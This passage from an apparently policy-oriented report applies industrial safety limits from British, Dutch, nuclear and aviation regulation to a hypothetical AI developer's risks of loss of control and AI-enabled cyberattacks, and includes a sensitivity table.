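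Equal shares would keep the combined risk within one line. Each hazard type at each of the five developers would get a fifteenth of the allowance, so a cyberattack that kills 100 people could happen at most once in 150,000 years at each developer. But a developer with negligible biological risk could not use that share for cyber risk, so some of the allowance would be wasted. A single limit on each developer's total risk would allow this trade, just as a rocket operator can now accept more risk from debris in return for less from toxic gas.

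Sharing a limit among companies is harder. If a sixth developer enters the market, each existing share falls from a fifth to a sixth, and existing safeguards may no longer be adequate. A company could also split in two to get a second share. Shares based on revenue or number of users would prevent this but would favour the largest companies.

Without such a division, the industry's risk grows with each new company. Five copies of the invented developer would expose everyone to a risk of about 5 in a million a year, which is above the broadly acceptable level, even though each company alone would be right at that level. Expected deaths would be about 40,000 a year. Nearly all of them would come from loss of control, where one company's risk does not reduce another's.

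### One model, one company or the whole industry

If the limit applied to each model, the developer could meet it at 100 deaths without making the public any safer, by dividing its business among 11 models that each carry an eleventh of the risk. Rocket regulation has this weakness, because its limits apply to each launch.

The unit would also have to include more than the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* focuses on AI systems, including the tools and interfaces connected to a model, because most risk analyses would have to assess the whole system. The same model might be fairly harmless in a chat window but dangerous with access to laboratory equipment.

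The nearest precedent for a limit on a whole company is HSE's rule that one company's chemical units in one location count as one activity. The emphasis on company control applies well to AI, but the single-location condition does not, because a model can run in several countries at once and harm people in all of them. HSE's 1988 limit for the reactor programme is a precedent for limiting a whole industry, but HSE only proposed it and dropped it four years later.

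### A year, a release or an hour of use

The British and Dutch limits are set per year, which makes it easy to add up the risks from different hazards. Aviation limits are set per hour of flight. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, American rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. A per-hour limit lets passengers compare aircraft, but it allows more accidents as people fly more. If an AI service had a 1 in a billion chance of causing a disaster in each hour of use, and people used it for a billion hours a year, it would cause one disaster a year on average.

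A yearly limit works best when the danger is fairly steady, as it is at a chemical site. Loss of control might be most likely in the months after a developer first uses a much more capable model. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 in the first year and zero in the next nine, the yearly average over the ten years is 1 in a million. The developer would therefore have to meet the limit every year, not only on average.

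In 2001, HSE accepted as a limited exception that some activities may be in the intolerable zone for a short time, such as when emergency services are saving lives. A developer might argue that a brief period of high risk would likewise make everyone safer later. But a rescue crew mostly risks its own members' lives to save people already in danger, whereas the developer would be risking everyone's life.

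### Harm done by other people

Most industrial criteria assume that accidents are unintended. The NRC excludes sabotage from its reactor safety goals, and HSE had no separate limit for deliberate interference. Industry therefore provides no good precedent for dividing responsibility between a company and a criminal who uses its product.

The developer's result can depend heavily on this choice. Suppose nine in ten of the cyberattacks would have happened without its models. If the limit covers only attacks the models make possible, the frequency falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year. The developer's excess over the British line at 100 deaths then falls from 10 times to 1.1 times, even though its safeguards have not improved.

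Koessler and colleagues would usually use marginal risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, but not for a new danger such as a rogue AI system, because there is no existing level of risk to subtract. Under this approach, the developer would count all of its loss-of-control risk but only part of its cyber risk.

The test of whether the harm would have happened without the model is also difficult to apply when there are several developers. If a criminal could have used any of five companies' models, the attack would still have happened if any one of them had been unavailable, so it would count against none of the five. If the attack needed two companies' models, it would count in full against both. A regulator adding up the industry's risk would have to count such an attack once and then decide how to divide it among the companies.

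### Models that nobody can recall

If the developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. The closest industrial precedent is radioactive waste. As HSE described in 1992, analysts add up the doses that everyone will receive from a routine discharge, now and in the future. When the doses continue far into the future, the estimates are so uncertain that analysts sometimes divide the total by time period. Kent notes that British policy on waste disposal gave future generations at least as much protection as people alive now.

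A developer could account for released weights in a similar way. Suppose one released model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 100 people, and remains useful to attackers for ten years. If the developer counts each year separately, this model alone uses its entire yearly allowance for events that kill 100 people. If it releases one such model a year, the combined chance reaches 1 in 1,000 a year by the tenth year, and it can't withdraw any of the models. If it instead counts all ten years of risk before release, the first model uses ten times the allowance. This second method is stricter, but the developer learns that it would exceed the limit while it can still withhold the model.

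Radioactive waste decays at a known rate, but the danger from a released model may grow for some years before it falls, because people can modify the model or combine it with better tools. The developer would also need a rule for who is responsible for harm from modified versions.

### Setting benefits against deaths

A limit on deaths treats a company that cures diseases the same as one that sells games. According to the US NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested in 1980 that limits on deaths should take benefits into account by depending on how much electricity a reactor generates. For every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the committee would have allowed at most ten delayed deaths from cancer, with a goal of fewer than two. It noted that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed an estimated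 10 to 200 people for the same amount of electricity.

The committee's limits for early deaths were five times stricter, allowing at most two for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. At that rate, 8,010 expected deaths a year would require generating about 40 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, more than the world generates. The committee also gave slightly more weight to accidents with many deaths, which would raise the requirement further.

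This method worked because reactors and coal plants both produce electricity, which a meter can measure. An AI developer's products have no common unit. British regulators scaled their scrutiny levels for ports by the tonnage of dangerous goods, but the number of words a model produces would be a poor measure of their value. The benefits and risks may also go to different people, since everyone could die from a loss of control over AI but not everyone uses it.

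The developer also should not simply subtract the lives it saves from the deaths it may cause. In HSE's system, benefits are a reason to tolerate a risk below the upper line, but they do not change the F-N curve. Kent similarly argues that a collider's benefits might justify its risk but can't make the risk negligible. In 1992, HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks, but no parliament represents everyone who would bear the developer's risk.

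### Changing one frequency tenfold

Engineers' estimates for the same accident often differ by a factor of ten or more. The table shows the effect of multiplying or dividing the frequency of loss of control by ten, with the other two frequencies unchanged.

| Loss of control a year | Individual risk a year | British individual criterion | Excess over British line at 100 deaths | At 1 million | At 8 billion |
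|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | 10.1 times | 1,010 times | 80,000 times |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | On the boundary | 10.1 times | 1,100 times | 800,000 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 in a million | Tolerable only if ALARP | 10.2 times | 2,000 times | 8 million times |

Changing the frequency changes only the results for individual risk. At the lowest frequency, the developer would also meet the Dutch individual limit for houses, and at the highest it would exceed that limit tenfold. The developer fails the British line in every case. The frequency of loss of control would have to be 800,000 times lower to meet the extended line at 8 billion deaths, so this result depends far more on the choice of rule than on any likely error in the estimate.

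Making the cyberattack ten times rarer barely changes individual risk, but it brings the developer close to passing at 100 deaths. The cyberattack alone would then be exactly on the British line, so it would pass if each hazard type had its own limit. If one limit applied to the total, the developer would still exceed it by 11%, because the two larger events also kill at least 100 people and so count toward the total.
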